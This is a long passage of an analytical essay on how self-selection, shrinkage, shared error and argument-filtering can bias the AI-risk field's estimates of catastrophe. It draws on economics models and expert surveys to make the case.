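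A warning about comparing speculative threats with well-studied ones still holds after these tests. titotal ran a version in which half the threats were speculative, with errors of two orders of magnitude, and half were well studied, with errors of one. In the median run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI at about 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal remarks that someone who considered the AI figure much less certain could accept both estimates and still conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat.

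One objection is that independent assessors with large errors should each put a different threat first, but AI, pandemics and nuclear war keep appearing at the top. titotal replies that the assessors have influenced each other for decades, so an early overestimate could have spread to the rest. Small errors and mutual influence could each explain the agreement. If titotal is right, the ranking has created a shared error about AI, and the entry threshold then adds a selection bias.

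### Shrinkage and its limits

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose that the true values of comparable options vary around an average μ (mu) with a standard deviation of *s*, and that errors have a standard deviation of σ. With normal curves the adjusted estimate is

μ + *k*(estimate − μ), where *k* = *s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

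Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards μ. Noisier estimates move further. If μ corresponds to 2% and *s* and σ are both 1.5 in log-odds, then *k* is one half and an estimate of 10% shrinks to 4.5%.

An adjusted estimate is the average true value of all the options that would have produced the same measurement. An analyst can therefore choose the option with the highest adjusted estimate without expecting its true value to fall short of that estimate. Her adjusted estimates already include all the information that led to her choice, so the choice gives her no new information about the errors.

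She does need the right μ, *s* and σ. If μ corresponded to 0.1% instead of 2%, the same estimate of 10% would shrink to 1.0%. Under titotal's assumptions, *k* is about 0.045, and an estimate of 5% shrinks to roughly one in two million. The assessor's study of the threat has hardly any effect on that figure. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions should come from, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the guarantee against bias fails if the assumed prior differs from the real distribution.

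A partial remedy is a hierarchical model, which fits the prior to the whole set of estimates. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), notes that both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one he co-wrote a year later take this approach. With several assessors per threat, such a model could use their disagreement to measure private error and treat the remaining differences between threats as differences in true risk. It would then include any overestimate that all the assessors share in the true risk. Shrinkage does not solve the problem for Van den Steen's decision-makers either, because each of them shrinks towards a different prior and not all of those priors can be correct.

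### When every member is right to believe her estimate

Suppose none of these difficulties arise. Everyone starts from the same correct prior and reports a correct posterior, a belief that gives the prior and the evidence their proper weights. The field's average belief is still typically too high.

Imagine two worlds, equally likely in advance. The true risk of AI catastrophe is 2% in one and 20% in the other. Each of 1,000 people studies the question and finds either alarming or reassuring evidence. In the high-risk world 800 of them find alarming evidence, and in the low-risk world 200 do. A person with alarming evidence should assign an 80% probability to being in the high-risk world, so her estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4%. The estimate of a person with reassuring evidence is 5.6%. If people enter the field only when their estimate is above 10%, everyone who enters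 will have found alarming evidence.

In the high-risk world, 800 members underestimate the risk by 3.6 points each. In the low-risk world, 200 members overestimate it by 14.4 points each. The underestimates and overestimates each total 2,880 points, so the average error over all members in both worlds is zero. If each world counts equally, however, the field's average is 5.4 points too high.

For the general proof, let θ be the true risk in log-odds, which varies between worlds according to the prior. In a world with risk θ, let *q*(θ) be the share of people who become members, and let *b*(θ) be the members' average overestimate. Let E denote an average over worlds.

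1. A correct posterior has an average error of zero given the person's evidence. Entry depends only on that evidence, so the errors of all entrants, pooled over worlds, also average zero: E[*qb*] = 0.
2. The covariance of *q* and *b* is E[*qb*] − E[*q*]E[*b*], which gives E[*b*] = −Cov(*q*, *b*) / E[*q*].
3. A higher risk brings in more people, so *q* rises with θ. The members' average rises by less than θ does, so *b* falls.
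4. A rising and a falling function of the same quantity have a negative covariance. Therefore E[*b*] is greater than zero.

With normal curves, *b* falls, as claimed in step 3, because shrinkage multiplies any change in the truth by *k*, which is less than one, and the threshold reduces that change further.

Correct shrinkage makes the field much smaller but does not make its average estimate accurate. In the running example, suppose the prior is centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and everyone shrinks their estimate correctly before deciding whether to enter. If the true risk is 2%, about 1.2% of people enter, compared with 13% without shrinkage, and the entrants' adjusted estimates of the risk still average 13%. Averaged over all possible values of the true risk, weighted by prior probability, the overestimate is just under 2.0 in log-odds, compared with 2.45 for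 unadjusted estimates when the true risk is 2%. This average assumes a population large enough that at least a few people enter whatever the true risk is.

Whether a reader should adopt a member's estimate therefore depends on how she found the member. If she picks one of the 1,000 people at random and that person turns out to have joined the field, she should adopt the 16.4% estimate, because members are four times as common in the high-risk world. If she instead asks someone at the field's conference, she will hear 16.4% in either world, so the answer is no evidence of which world she is in. She should stay at 11%, the average of the two risks, until she learns how many of the 1,000 people did not join.

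## Private error, shared error and better-informed entrants

The calculations so far have mostly left out shared error. Call it *S*. A person's estimate in log-odds is then

estimate = θ + *S* + σ*Z*

and she enters if *Z* exceeds α = (*c* − θ − *S*)/σ. Everyone has the same *S*, so entrants can differ from outsiders only in *Z*, their private error. The field's average is

θ + *S* + σλ(α)

Shared error shifts the average belief of any fixed group by its full amount, whether the group is inside or outside the field. But if the entry threshold stays the same, shared error also changes who is in each group. The table adds shared error to the running example, in which the true risk is 2%.

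| Shared error in log-odds | Average of everyone who could enter | Share entering | Entrants' average | Average of those who stay out | Selection bias in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75% | 3.6% | 17% | 0.66% | 3.29 |
| 0 | 2% | 13% | 19% | 1.4% | 2.45 |
| +1 | 5.3% | 32% | 23% | 2.5% | 1.67 |
| +2 | 13% | 58% | 29% | 3.6% | 1.01 |

A shared error of +1 multiplies everyone's odds by 2.7, but the entrants' average rises only from 19% to 23%. The higher estimates bring in people with smaller private errors, which reduces the selection bias. An observer can therefore infer little from a field's average about how much of its error is shared. The fraction of people who enter doesn't help either, since an observer who used it to estimate the true risk would get 5.3% in the third row.

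### What disagreement measures

In every row of the table, the beliefs of people who could have entered have the same standard deviation, 1.5. How much these people disagree determines how far selection can distort the average. If they all put the risk at 20%, selection could not distort it, but they could all be wrong by a factor of ten.

Accounting researchers separated the two kinds of error in forecasts of company earnings. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, let *D* be the expected variance among the analysts' forecasts and *C* the variance of the error they share. With *N* analysts, they showed that

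expected squared error of one forecast = *C* + *D*

expected squared error of the average forecast = *C* + *D*/*N*

In the running example, *D* is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. If shared error has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 people picked at random has a typical error of 1.01, compared with 0.15 without shared error. Shared error doesn't change how much the 100 people disagree with each other.

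To find *C*, a researcher has to compare many average forecasts with the earnings companies later announce. Nobody can make that kind of comparison for AI catastrophe. Economic forecasters face a milder version of the problem. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, found that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability forecasters expect from future shocks common to all of them, so how well disagreement approximates uncertainty depends on how stable the environment is and how far ahead people forecast. Forecasts of AI catastrophe look decades ahead in a field that changes every few months, so disagreement probably understates the uncertainty by a lot.

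The accounting model assumes that any information shared by two analysts is shared by all of them. But people who think about AI form clusters, and some information is shared only within a cluster. Suppose a tenth of the population reads an online forum, and a mistaken argument there raises every reader's estimate by 2 in log-odds. In the running example, 58% of the readers would then enter, compared with 13% of everyone else. Readers would make up a third of the field, and its average would rise to 22%. The threshold selects for this error because only some people have it, but averaging over the readers cannot remove it because they all share it.

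A forum can influence survey answers even when no one makes a bad argument. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger suggested that respondents who were following an earlier forum debate might have anchored on it, or might have known he expected a high risk and wanted to please him. A commenter repeated these suggestions but would not have predicted a large effect.

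### People who see the danger first

Everyone in the running example is equally good at estimating the risk. In reality, some people know more than others, and they may be the ones who join the field. If so, the field's average could be more credible than the outsiders'. Daniel allowed for this possibility in his 2021 comment.

In one hypothetical population, half the people have studied the matter closely and estimate the risk with a σ of only 0.5. The other half have never looked into it and assume 1%, because most predicted catastrophes don't happen. If the true risk is 30%, nearly all of the first half enter the field and none of the second half do, so the field's average is almost exactly right. Agreement among the outsiders adds no evidence, because they all rely on the same default. If the true risk is 2%, only about one person in 5,700 enters, so a sizeable field would be good evidence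 of danger.

Some experimental evidence shows that self-selection can improve a group's judgement. In *Making a Wiser Crowd*, Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and colleagues (2018) let some participants choose which questions to answer and assigned questions to others. The crowds who chose their questions were more accurate. But they chose questions they thought they knew something about, whereas people in the threshold model join because of the answer they have reached. If everyone who knew a lot about AI joined the field regardless of what they concluded, there would be no selection bias.

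Worried AI experts tend to know more about the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. When asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and academics averaged 3.27.

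This fits the vanguard story, but people also learn a field's vocabulary by joining it, as astrologers do, even if the field's claims are false. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, which may matter just as much for judging the risk. And the sample is weak, since only about 10% of the people invited took part and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

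Some people who know little will be far too worried, so we shouldn't assume that they all give low estimates. Suppose instead that half the population is well informed, with a σ of 0.5, and half is poorly informed, with a σ of 2. There is no shared error, and the entry threshold is 10%.

| | True risk 30% | True risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the well informed who enter | 99.7% | 0.035% |
| Share of the poorly informed who enter | 75% | 20% |
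| Share of everyone who enters | 87% | 10% |
| Well-informed people as a share of the field | 57% | 0.2% |
| Entrants' average | 38% | 25% |
| Average of those who stay out | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The field is worried and the outsiders are not, whether the true risk is 30% or 2%. If it is 30%, the field is close to the truth, and most outsiders are poorly informed people who happened to guess low. If it is 2%, the outsiders are close, and nearly every member of the field knows little and happened to guess high. Well-informed people are more likely than others to join only if the true risk is above the threshold for joining. A defender of the field therefore cannot infer that members are well informed from the fact that they joined, and then cite their knowledge as independent evidence of danger.

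This does not change if knowledgeable people are more likely to consider joining the field. Suppose they are ten times as likely as others to consider it, and everyone who does still joins only if their estimate of the risk is above 10%. If the true risk is 30%, the field's average falls from 38% to 31%, close to the true value. If the true risk is 2%, the average stays at 25%, because almost none of the well-informed people have estimates high enough to join.

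As in the running example, an observer can use the field's average to tell the worlds apart only if they know how large the errors are. If the poorly informed half had a σ of 2.8 instead of 2, the field in the 2% world would also average 38%.

The share of people who enter is again more useful. Even with the larger errors, it is only 14% in the 2% world, far below the 87% in the 30% world. Field cites an AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. If these researchers were the population of the two-type example, a share of 40% would imply a true risk of about 8%, far from both 2% and 30%. Any shared error would distort that estimate, and people who answer surveys are self-selected too. Most of these researchers do not work on AI safety, so many people above the threshold stay out for other reasons. An observer who counted only the field's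 members would underestimate how many people are worried.

She could also use a test unrelated to AI to find well-informed people, then ask them what they believe. In the 30% world nearly all of them would give estimates above 10%, and in the 2% world nearly all would give estimates below it. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI was only 0.38%, which counts against the vanguard story. This evidence isn't conclusive, because skill at forecasting next year's events may not carry over to an unprecedented technology, and a forecaster who became convinced of the danger might have left forecasting to work on it.

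### How newcomers turn selection into shared error

People who consider joining the field usually ask what its members think. If they treat the members' average belief as the average of a random sample of informed opinion, the private errors that led the first members to join will influence everyone who comes later.

Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, worked out what happens when investors make a similar mistake. Each investor has a new project and a rough impression of it, but does not know how impressions relate to profits. So she looks at past projects that give her the same impression, and invests if their average return was higher than the cost. But she can look only at projects that somebody carried out, and whoever carried out a project had formed a favourable impression of it.

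Suppose half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. To any one investor, a lucrative business is equally likely to look good or medium, and a poor one is equally likely to look medium or bad. Investors form their impressions independently of one another. A business that looks medium is then lucrative half the time, and we can assume those odds are too low to justify the cost of opening it. Investors who know the odds open only businesses that look good to them, and all of those are lucrative.

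A newcomer who studies the open businesses finds that half of them look medium to her and that all of these have succeeded. She concludes that medium-looking businesses are safe and opens one. If all investors reason as she does, some poor businesses open too, and the success rate among those that look medium falls to two thirds, which is still higher than the true rate of one half. If a two-thirds success rate covers the cost, the mistake persists indefinitely.

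For the general proof, let *H*(*a*, *z*) be the expected return of a project that gives one investor the impression *a* and another investor an impression better than *z*. If earlier investors acted only on impressions better than *z*, the recorded projects that give a newcomer the impression *a* have an average return of *H*(*a*, *z*). She needs the average over all projects that give her that impression, including those that nobody carried out. As long as a better impression is stronger evidence of a higher return, *H* rises with *z*, so the records make her too optimistic.

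The bias disappears if everyone forms the same impression of a project, since the newcomer then learns nothing new from the earlier investor's impression. Skilled investors make the bias worse for everyone who copies them, because they reject more bad projects and leave a record with fewer failures.

Jehiel also considered successive cohorts that each learn only from the one before. In one example, projects gain or lose one unit with equal probability, impressions have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the best policy is to invest in half of the projects. If the first cohort carries out every project, the second has complete records and invests in the correct 50%. The third sees only the projects the second chose and invests in 70%. The third cohort's extra failures make the fourth more cautious, so it invests in 60%, and later cohorts settle at about 63%.

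People make this mistake even when they have the information to avoid it. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, told participants that a project would succeed if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Each participant saw one die and could do best by investing only on a 9 or a 10, which come up 20% of the time. In the last five rounds, those who saw the results of all their group members' projects invested 28% of the time. Those who saw only the results of projects that others had carried out invested 8 percentage points more often. When a computer that could see all three dice replaced one group member, the increase was 14 points. When everyone in a group saw the same die, the researchers found no significant increase, as Jehiel's model predicts.

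Newcomers to AI safety see only other people's estimates, whereas these investors see real profits and losses, so if too many people invest, the failures eventually appear in the records.

The adapted model has two versions. In both, each generation first forms its own estimates as in the running example, and a person enters if her final estimate is above 10%. In the first version, everyone averages her own estimate, in log-odds, with the average of the previous generation's entrants, which also halves the private errors. In the second, the previous entrants' average shifts everyone's estimate by the same amount as in the first, but people still disagree as much as before, perhaps because they judge the details for themselves.

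| Version and generation | Average of everyone who could enter | Share entering | Entrants' average | Average of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions, first generation | 2% | 13% | 19% | 1.4% |
| Smaller private errors, second generation | 6.5% | 26% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Smaller private errors, third generation | 5.6% | 20% | 14% | 4.4% |
| Private errors unchanged, second generation | 6.5% | 38% | 24% | 2.7% |
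| Private errors unchanged, third generation | 7.4% | 41% | 25% | 2.9% |

In the second generation, the average belief among everyone who could enter is more than three times the true risk. The first entrants' private errors have become a shared error of 1.2 in log-odds, which affects even the people who stay out. A survey of outsiders, which came close to the truth in the first generation, now gives too high a figure in both versions.

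The first version is harder to detect. The entrants' average falls from 19% to 15% and people disagree only half as much, but more than half of the entrants' remaining overestimate is now shared error. No measure of disagreement would reveal that error, so the field looks as if it is becoming more moderate and more reliable.

In both versions the estimates level off only because people keep giving half the weight to their own evidence. If their estimates instead scattered around the field's average, with private errors of the usual size, the entrants' average would rise from 19% to 34% and then to 44%. A newcomer who knew the threshold and the size of the private errors could avoid all this by correcting the first entrants' average before using it. Subtracting the selection bias of 2.45 from the log-odds of 19% would give her 2%, and if everyone did the same, no shared error would arise.

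## Dropping out while hearing the arguments

In the models so far, people weigh the whole case for danger and then join the field or stay out. In practice, most people hear the case in stages and can stop at any point. Defenders of an unusual claim often say that nearly everyone who has engaged with the arguments accepts them. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which this can happen even when the claim is false.

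A listener hears a first round of arguments and judges how compelling it is. Her judgment equals the round's true strength plus a random error that averages zero. If she finds the round compelling enough, she explains her remaining objections and hears a second round in reply. Otherwise, she stops. Each round therefore works like the entry threshold, except that only people who passed one round hear the next.

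Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a series of five arguments, and the true strength of each argument is exactly at the bar for continuing. Because listeners make errors in judging strength, half of them rate each argument above the bar and stay, while the rest leave. After the first argument 500 people remain, then 250, 125, 63 and finally 31, or about 3% of those who started. All 31 believe the claim, since anyone who didn't would have left.

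Trammell adds that if people were picked at random and forced to hear every argument, most would not be persuaded. Whether that is true depends on how the arguments are related. If the conclusion needs all of them, as with Carlsmith's six premises, a listener who finds one weak has reason to reject the conclusion, and only 31 of 1,000 forced listeners would accept it. But if the five rounds give separate reasons for the same conclusion, a listener might sensibly accept it once three seem compelling, and 500 of the 1,000 would. In that case, 156 of the 500 people who left after the first round would have come to believe the claim if they had stayed, so their scepticism is also a poor guide.

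The believers' unanimity is not evidence of how strong the arguments are. If each round's true strength were one standard deviation of error above the bar, 42% of people would remain after five rounds, compared with about one in 10,000 if it were one standard deviation below. Everyone who remained would believe the claim in both cases. As with entry into the field, an observer can learn more from the share of people who got through, but calculating that share requires counting everyone who dropped out, including those who lost interest after one blog post.

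### Why each sceptic seems to be wrong

Trammell's second result is about long arguments in which every step looks plausible. The table shows how many of 1,000 people remain after each round, under three assumptions about the share of listeners each round persuades.

| People remaining after | Persuades 50% | Persuades 80% | Persuades 80% of one half of the population and 20% of the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
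| Round 1 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| Round 2 | 250 | 640 | 340 |
| Round 3 | 125 | 512 | 260 |
| Round 4 | 63 | 410 | 206 |
| Round 5 | 31 | 328 | 164 |

When each round persuades 80% of its listeners, 512 of the 640 people who hear the third step accept it, so the sceptics who stop there are outnumbered four to one. The same ratio holds at every other step. A believer can therefore correctly tell any sceptic that most people who know the reply to his objection think the objection is mistaken. Yet 672 of the original 1,000 people reject the conclusion, and they may be right to. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%.

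In the last column, some people are easier to persuade than others. The arguments in every round are equally strong, but the first round persuades 50% of its listeners and the fifth persuades 80%, because most of the people who are hard to persuade have dropped out by then. To those who stay, the arguments seem to get stronger with each round.

Noosphere89 also quotes a commenter, 1a3orn, who noticed that a weak early argument can protect the later ones. Weakening the first round in the last column by one standard deviation of error would cut the audience for the second round from 500 to 235, and the share of that audience who are hard to persuade from 20% to 7%. Fewer people would then be left to object to later arguments. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible story drives away everyone except the most likely victims. This can happen without anyone intending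 it, because belief systems that happen to start with a weak argument will meet fewer refutations.

Noosphere89 worries about fields where a few people are far more capable than the rest. A small group with an extreme view might be the only people able to follow the argument, or the filter might have selected people who were mistaken, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell which. According to a passage in the same post, machine learning relies more on experiment and engineering than theoretical physics does, and success in it probably depends less on exceptional ability. That would make the first possibility somewhat less likely for AI.

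### Bad objections and impatient listeners

Under the post, a commenter, Raemon, objected that this treats critics' opinions as votes and ignores what the critics say. Raemon had been slow to accept the case for AI risk because clever people can make a complicated argument convincing even when it is false. Raemon read replies to the case over four years, including the economist Robin Hanson's, and decided that the critics had not understood or addressed its main points. If capable people keep trying to refute a claim and fail to address it, that is some evidence for the claim.

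How strongly poor criticism supports a claim depends on how often critics would miss the point if the claim were false. When each round persuades half of its listeners, 969 people end up as sceptics. Of these, 750 stopped after one or two rounds and only 31 heard all five. Most published criticism would then look ill-informed to a believer whether or not the claim was true. The believer judging the criticism has also passed through the filter. Raemon's stronger evidence is that some critics now engage with most of the real points and still don't make a convincing case that the risk is small, though a few suggest different ways of thinking about how to respond. Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism counts in favour of a claim, but replied that the filter is usually so strong that arguments can provide only limited evidence.

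Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that people hear arguments in order and leave at the first bad one. Steiner thought it more plausible that they pick up all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the subject as a whole, but expected this to make little difference. In a simple version, the believers do remain unanimous. Suppose each of five arguments has an even chance of convincing a listener, and she gives up as soon as the unconvincing ones outnumber the convincing ones. About 31% of people now reach the end instead of 3%, and all of them found at least three of the five arguments convincing, compared with half of people if everyone had to listen to the end. The second result is weakened more, because a sceptic who is tired of the whole subject has no single objection that a majority can declare mistaken.

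### Do the worried know more?

Surveys could find evidence of this kind of filter. When each round persuades half of its listeners, believers have heard five rounds and sceptics an average of 1.8, so believers would know far more about the arguments than sceptics do, even if the claim were false.

The link between knowledge and concern in Field's survey fits this pattern. He emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper. Most had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme where he did the work. The 111 who responded rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from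 42 interviews with AI experts.

A third of them had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than the people in charge of them. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

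The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew less safety vocabulary. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

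These associations are weaker than they look. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The 15% who trusted the off switch were about four people. The safety researchers' nine average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven researchers in the group. Seven people who know the vocabulary and feel strongly about the risk could produce a good part of such a weak correlation. People can also have the idea without knowing the vocabulary. Just over half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the term for that prediction.

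Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) omits this hedge and cites him as showing that experts disagree partly because they differ in how much they have been exposed to the main safety considerations. But concern can also lead to exposure, since people who find the first arguments convincing go on to read more.

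A much larger sample has the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers said how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Of the 1,113 who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal", 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of the 621 who had thought about them little or very little, 34% did. An extremely good outcome was given more than a 10% chance by 41% of the first group and 68% of the second.

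The size of this association is uncertain because the published tables contradict each other. In one table, 71% of a group gave more than 10%, so that group's median must be above 10%, but another table lists the median for an extremely bad outcome as 5% in both groups. On a separate question about extinction, the median was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. The gap is 0.63 in log-odds, less than half the standard deviation of private errors in the running example.

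Grace and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret the association. Thinking about a topic presumably improves a person's predictions, but some people think about it because they are already concerned. The researchers described the survey vaguely in the invitations and paid respondents $50 so that people with strong views would not be the only ones to answer. Those precautions help limit bias in who took part, but they don't address why some participants had spent more time on the question than others. Field separated his respondents by career to limit self-selection, but people within each career still chose how much to read.

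### Letting chance choose the listeners

A researcher could separate learning from selection by deciding at random who hears the arguments. She would recruit AI experts without telling them the topic, record their estimates, and assign each of them by coin toss either to sit through all five rounds or to read something unrelated for the same length of time. The two groups would be alike on average in temperament, earlier reading and initial concern, so any later difference between their average estimates beyond chance would come from the arguments. She would also need a final estimate from everyone, including those who walked out after the first round, because counting only the people who stayed would reintroduce Trammell's filter.

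Field ran a small trial along these lines within his survey. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated their agreement with the nine statements before and after. Three texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about powerful technologies. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

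This is weak evidence that arguments don't persuade experts. The reading took under five minutes, whereas Raemon took four years. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past it, which leaves about 22 for each text. With so few, comparing final answers could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on a five-point scale, although measuring each person's change could detect a smaller one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 5% to 9%, a trial would need about 90 people in each group if estimates vary as much as in the running example, or about 360 if they vary as much as those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

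Even a large trial would measure how persuasive the arguments are, and flawed arguments can persuade people too, so the researcher could not tell whether people had learned something true or all made the same mistake. She could give a third group both the arguments and the best counterarguments. If estimates rose after the arguments and fell back after the counterarguments, people who stop listening halfway would be a worse guide than those who hear both sides, whichever side they stopped on.

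## Pay, skill and futility as reasons to enter or stay out

Someone who accepts every argument that AI is dangerous may still keep her old job because she needs the salary, lacks the mathematics, or believes that nothing she could do would help. Someone else may take a safety job despite a fairly low estimate of the risk, because it pays well and she enjoys the problems. The more such reasons matter, the less a field's membership depends on beliefs about the risk, and the smaller the selection bias should be.

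Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1951, when A. D. Roy imagined an economy with two occupations, hunting rabbits and fishing. Williams (2015), in *Self-selection*, explains that Roy's contemporaries treated the distribution of incomes as a historical accident, whereas Roy asked what happens if people choose the occupation in which they do better. Suppose four villagers could earn the following amounts per day:

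| | Fishing | Hunting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asa | 12 | 5 | Fishing |
| Bea | 8 | 9 | Hunting |
| Cal | 4 | 6 | Hunting |
| Dot | 8 | 4 | Fishing |
| Average of all four | 8 | 6 | |

The two who fish earn 10 on average, although the four would average 8 if they all fished. The two who hunt average 7.5, although the four would average 6 if they all hunted. Each occupation's members are a selected sample, so their pay is a poor guide to what a random villager would earn there. Bea could fish as well as Dot, but hunts because she is even better at it.

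People don't always join the occupation or country where their skills are above average. In 1987 the economist George Borjas applied Roy's model to migrants, who compare their income at home with their income abroad. If skill earns a larger premium at home than abroad, the least skilled gain most by moving. Williams reports that Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson tested this on Norwegians who left for the United States when its borders were essentially open. Incomes were more unequal in Norway, so the model predicts that emigrants came from the lower end of the skill range. Emigrants born in towns did, and their fathers' households were 5.8 percentage points less likely to own assets than those of town-born men who stayed. The evidence for men born in the countryside was mixed.

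### Belief as one reason among several

In the belief version of Roy's model, the estimate takes the place of skill. Let *X* stand for all of a person's other reasons for joining: the pay compared with her next-best job, her taste for the work, her skill at it, and how much she would value reducing the risk. Measure *X* in log-odds, so that a person with an *X* of 1 will join with an estimate that is lower by 1 than an average person would need. She enters if

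estimate + *X* > *c*

The left-hand side is her inclination to enter. Let *W* be that inclination, standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and let *t* be the cut-off on the same scale. She enters if *W* > *t*.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between people's estimates and their inclination to enter. If both follow normal curves, the private error *Z* splits into two parts:

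*Z* = ρ*W* + √(1 − ρ²)*U*

where *U* is a standard normal variable unrelated to *W*. Entry depends only on *W*, so *U* still averages zero among the entrants, while *W* averages the inverse Mills ratio λ(*t*). Therefore *Z* averages ρλ(*t*), and

selection bias = ρσλ(*t*)

Borjas's expression for migrants' earnings has the same form, and James Heckman's method for correcting self-selected samples uses the same correlation. When ρ is 1, belief alone decides who enters, and the formula reduces to the one for a single entry threshold. If *X* has a standard deviation of τ and is unrelated to people's estimates, ρ is σ/√(σ² + τ²), which gives the earlier result for people with different thresholds.

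Suppose ρ is 0.5 in the running example, so that estimates account for a quarter of the variation in people's inclination to enter. To isolate the effect of ρ, let 13% of people enter as before, which keeps *t* at 1.13 and λ at 1.63. The bias is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.63, or 1.22, half its former size, and the entrants' average falls from about 19% to 6.5%. Someone whose other reasons for entering were average would enter only if they put the risk at 38% or higher. But most entrants have stronger other reasons, and nearly two thirds of all entrants put the risk below 10%.

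The table gives the entrants' average for other values of ρ and other shares of people entering. The true risk is 2% throughout.

| Correlation ρ | 1% enter | 5% enter | 13% enter | 30% enter | 50% enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 31% | 19% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| −0.2 | 0.91% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

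An outsider can also learn more about the true risk from a field that people join for many reasons. If the true risk rose from 2% to 10% and people's other reasons stayed the same, the average estimate in a field with a ρ of 0.5 would rise from 6.5% to 21%. Under the sharp threshold, it would rise only from 19% to 27%. The field with a ρ of 0.5 looks less united, because its members' estimates have a standard deviation of 1.34, compared with 0.64 under the sharp threshold.

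That is almost exactly the 1.35 implied by the safety leaders' answers, but the match doesn't show that ρ is 0.5, because a sharp threshold with larger private errors fits nearly as well. The average doesn't identify ρ either, since it depends on the product of ρ and σ. If 13% of people enter, the average is 19% whether σ is 1.5 and ρ is 1 or σ is 3.0 and ρ is 0.5.

### When the other reasons depend on the estimate

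If the other reasons are unrelated to people's estimates, then with a σ of 1.5, a ρ of 0.5 requires those reasons to have a standard deviation of 2.6. They probably are related, however. Someone who worries about AI is more likely to have friends in the field who can tell her about jobs. Someone who trusts AI is more likely to have built a career at a company that develops it, and so to give up more by leaving. Both tendencies would raise ρ. But engineers who are impressed by AI may think a catastrophe more likely and also have the best-paid alternatives, which would lower ρ.

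Even a fairly weak correlation between the estimate and *X* has a large effect. A correlation of 0.3 raises ρ to 0.68 and the entrants' average to 9.6%, while −0.3 lowers them to 0.28 and 3.9%. A correlation below about −0.58 would make ρ negative, and members would then give lower estimates than outsiders, as in the last row of the table. Under Roy's model, a field devoted to preventing a catastrophe therefore doesn't necessarily overestimate its probability, although the field's purpose makes a negative ρ unlikely.

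Some of these results depend on the normal curve. Honore and Heckman (1990) showed in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* that most of the major implications of Roy's model still hold if differences in skill follow a log-concave distribution, one whose density has a logarithm that never curves upwards. Likewise, when belief alone decides entry and private errors are log-concave, the entrants' average belief can't fall as the true risk rises. Student's *t* distribution isn't log-concave, which is why it produced a more worried field when the true risk was lower.

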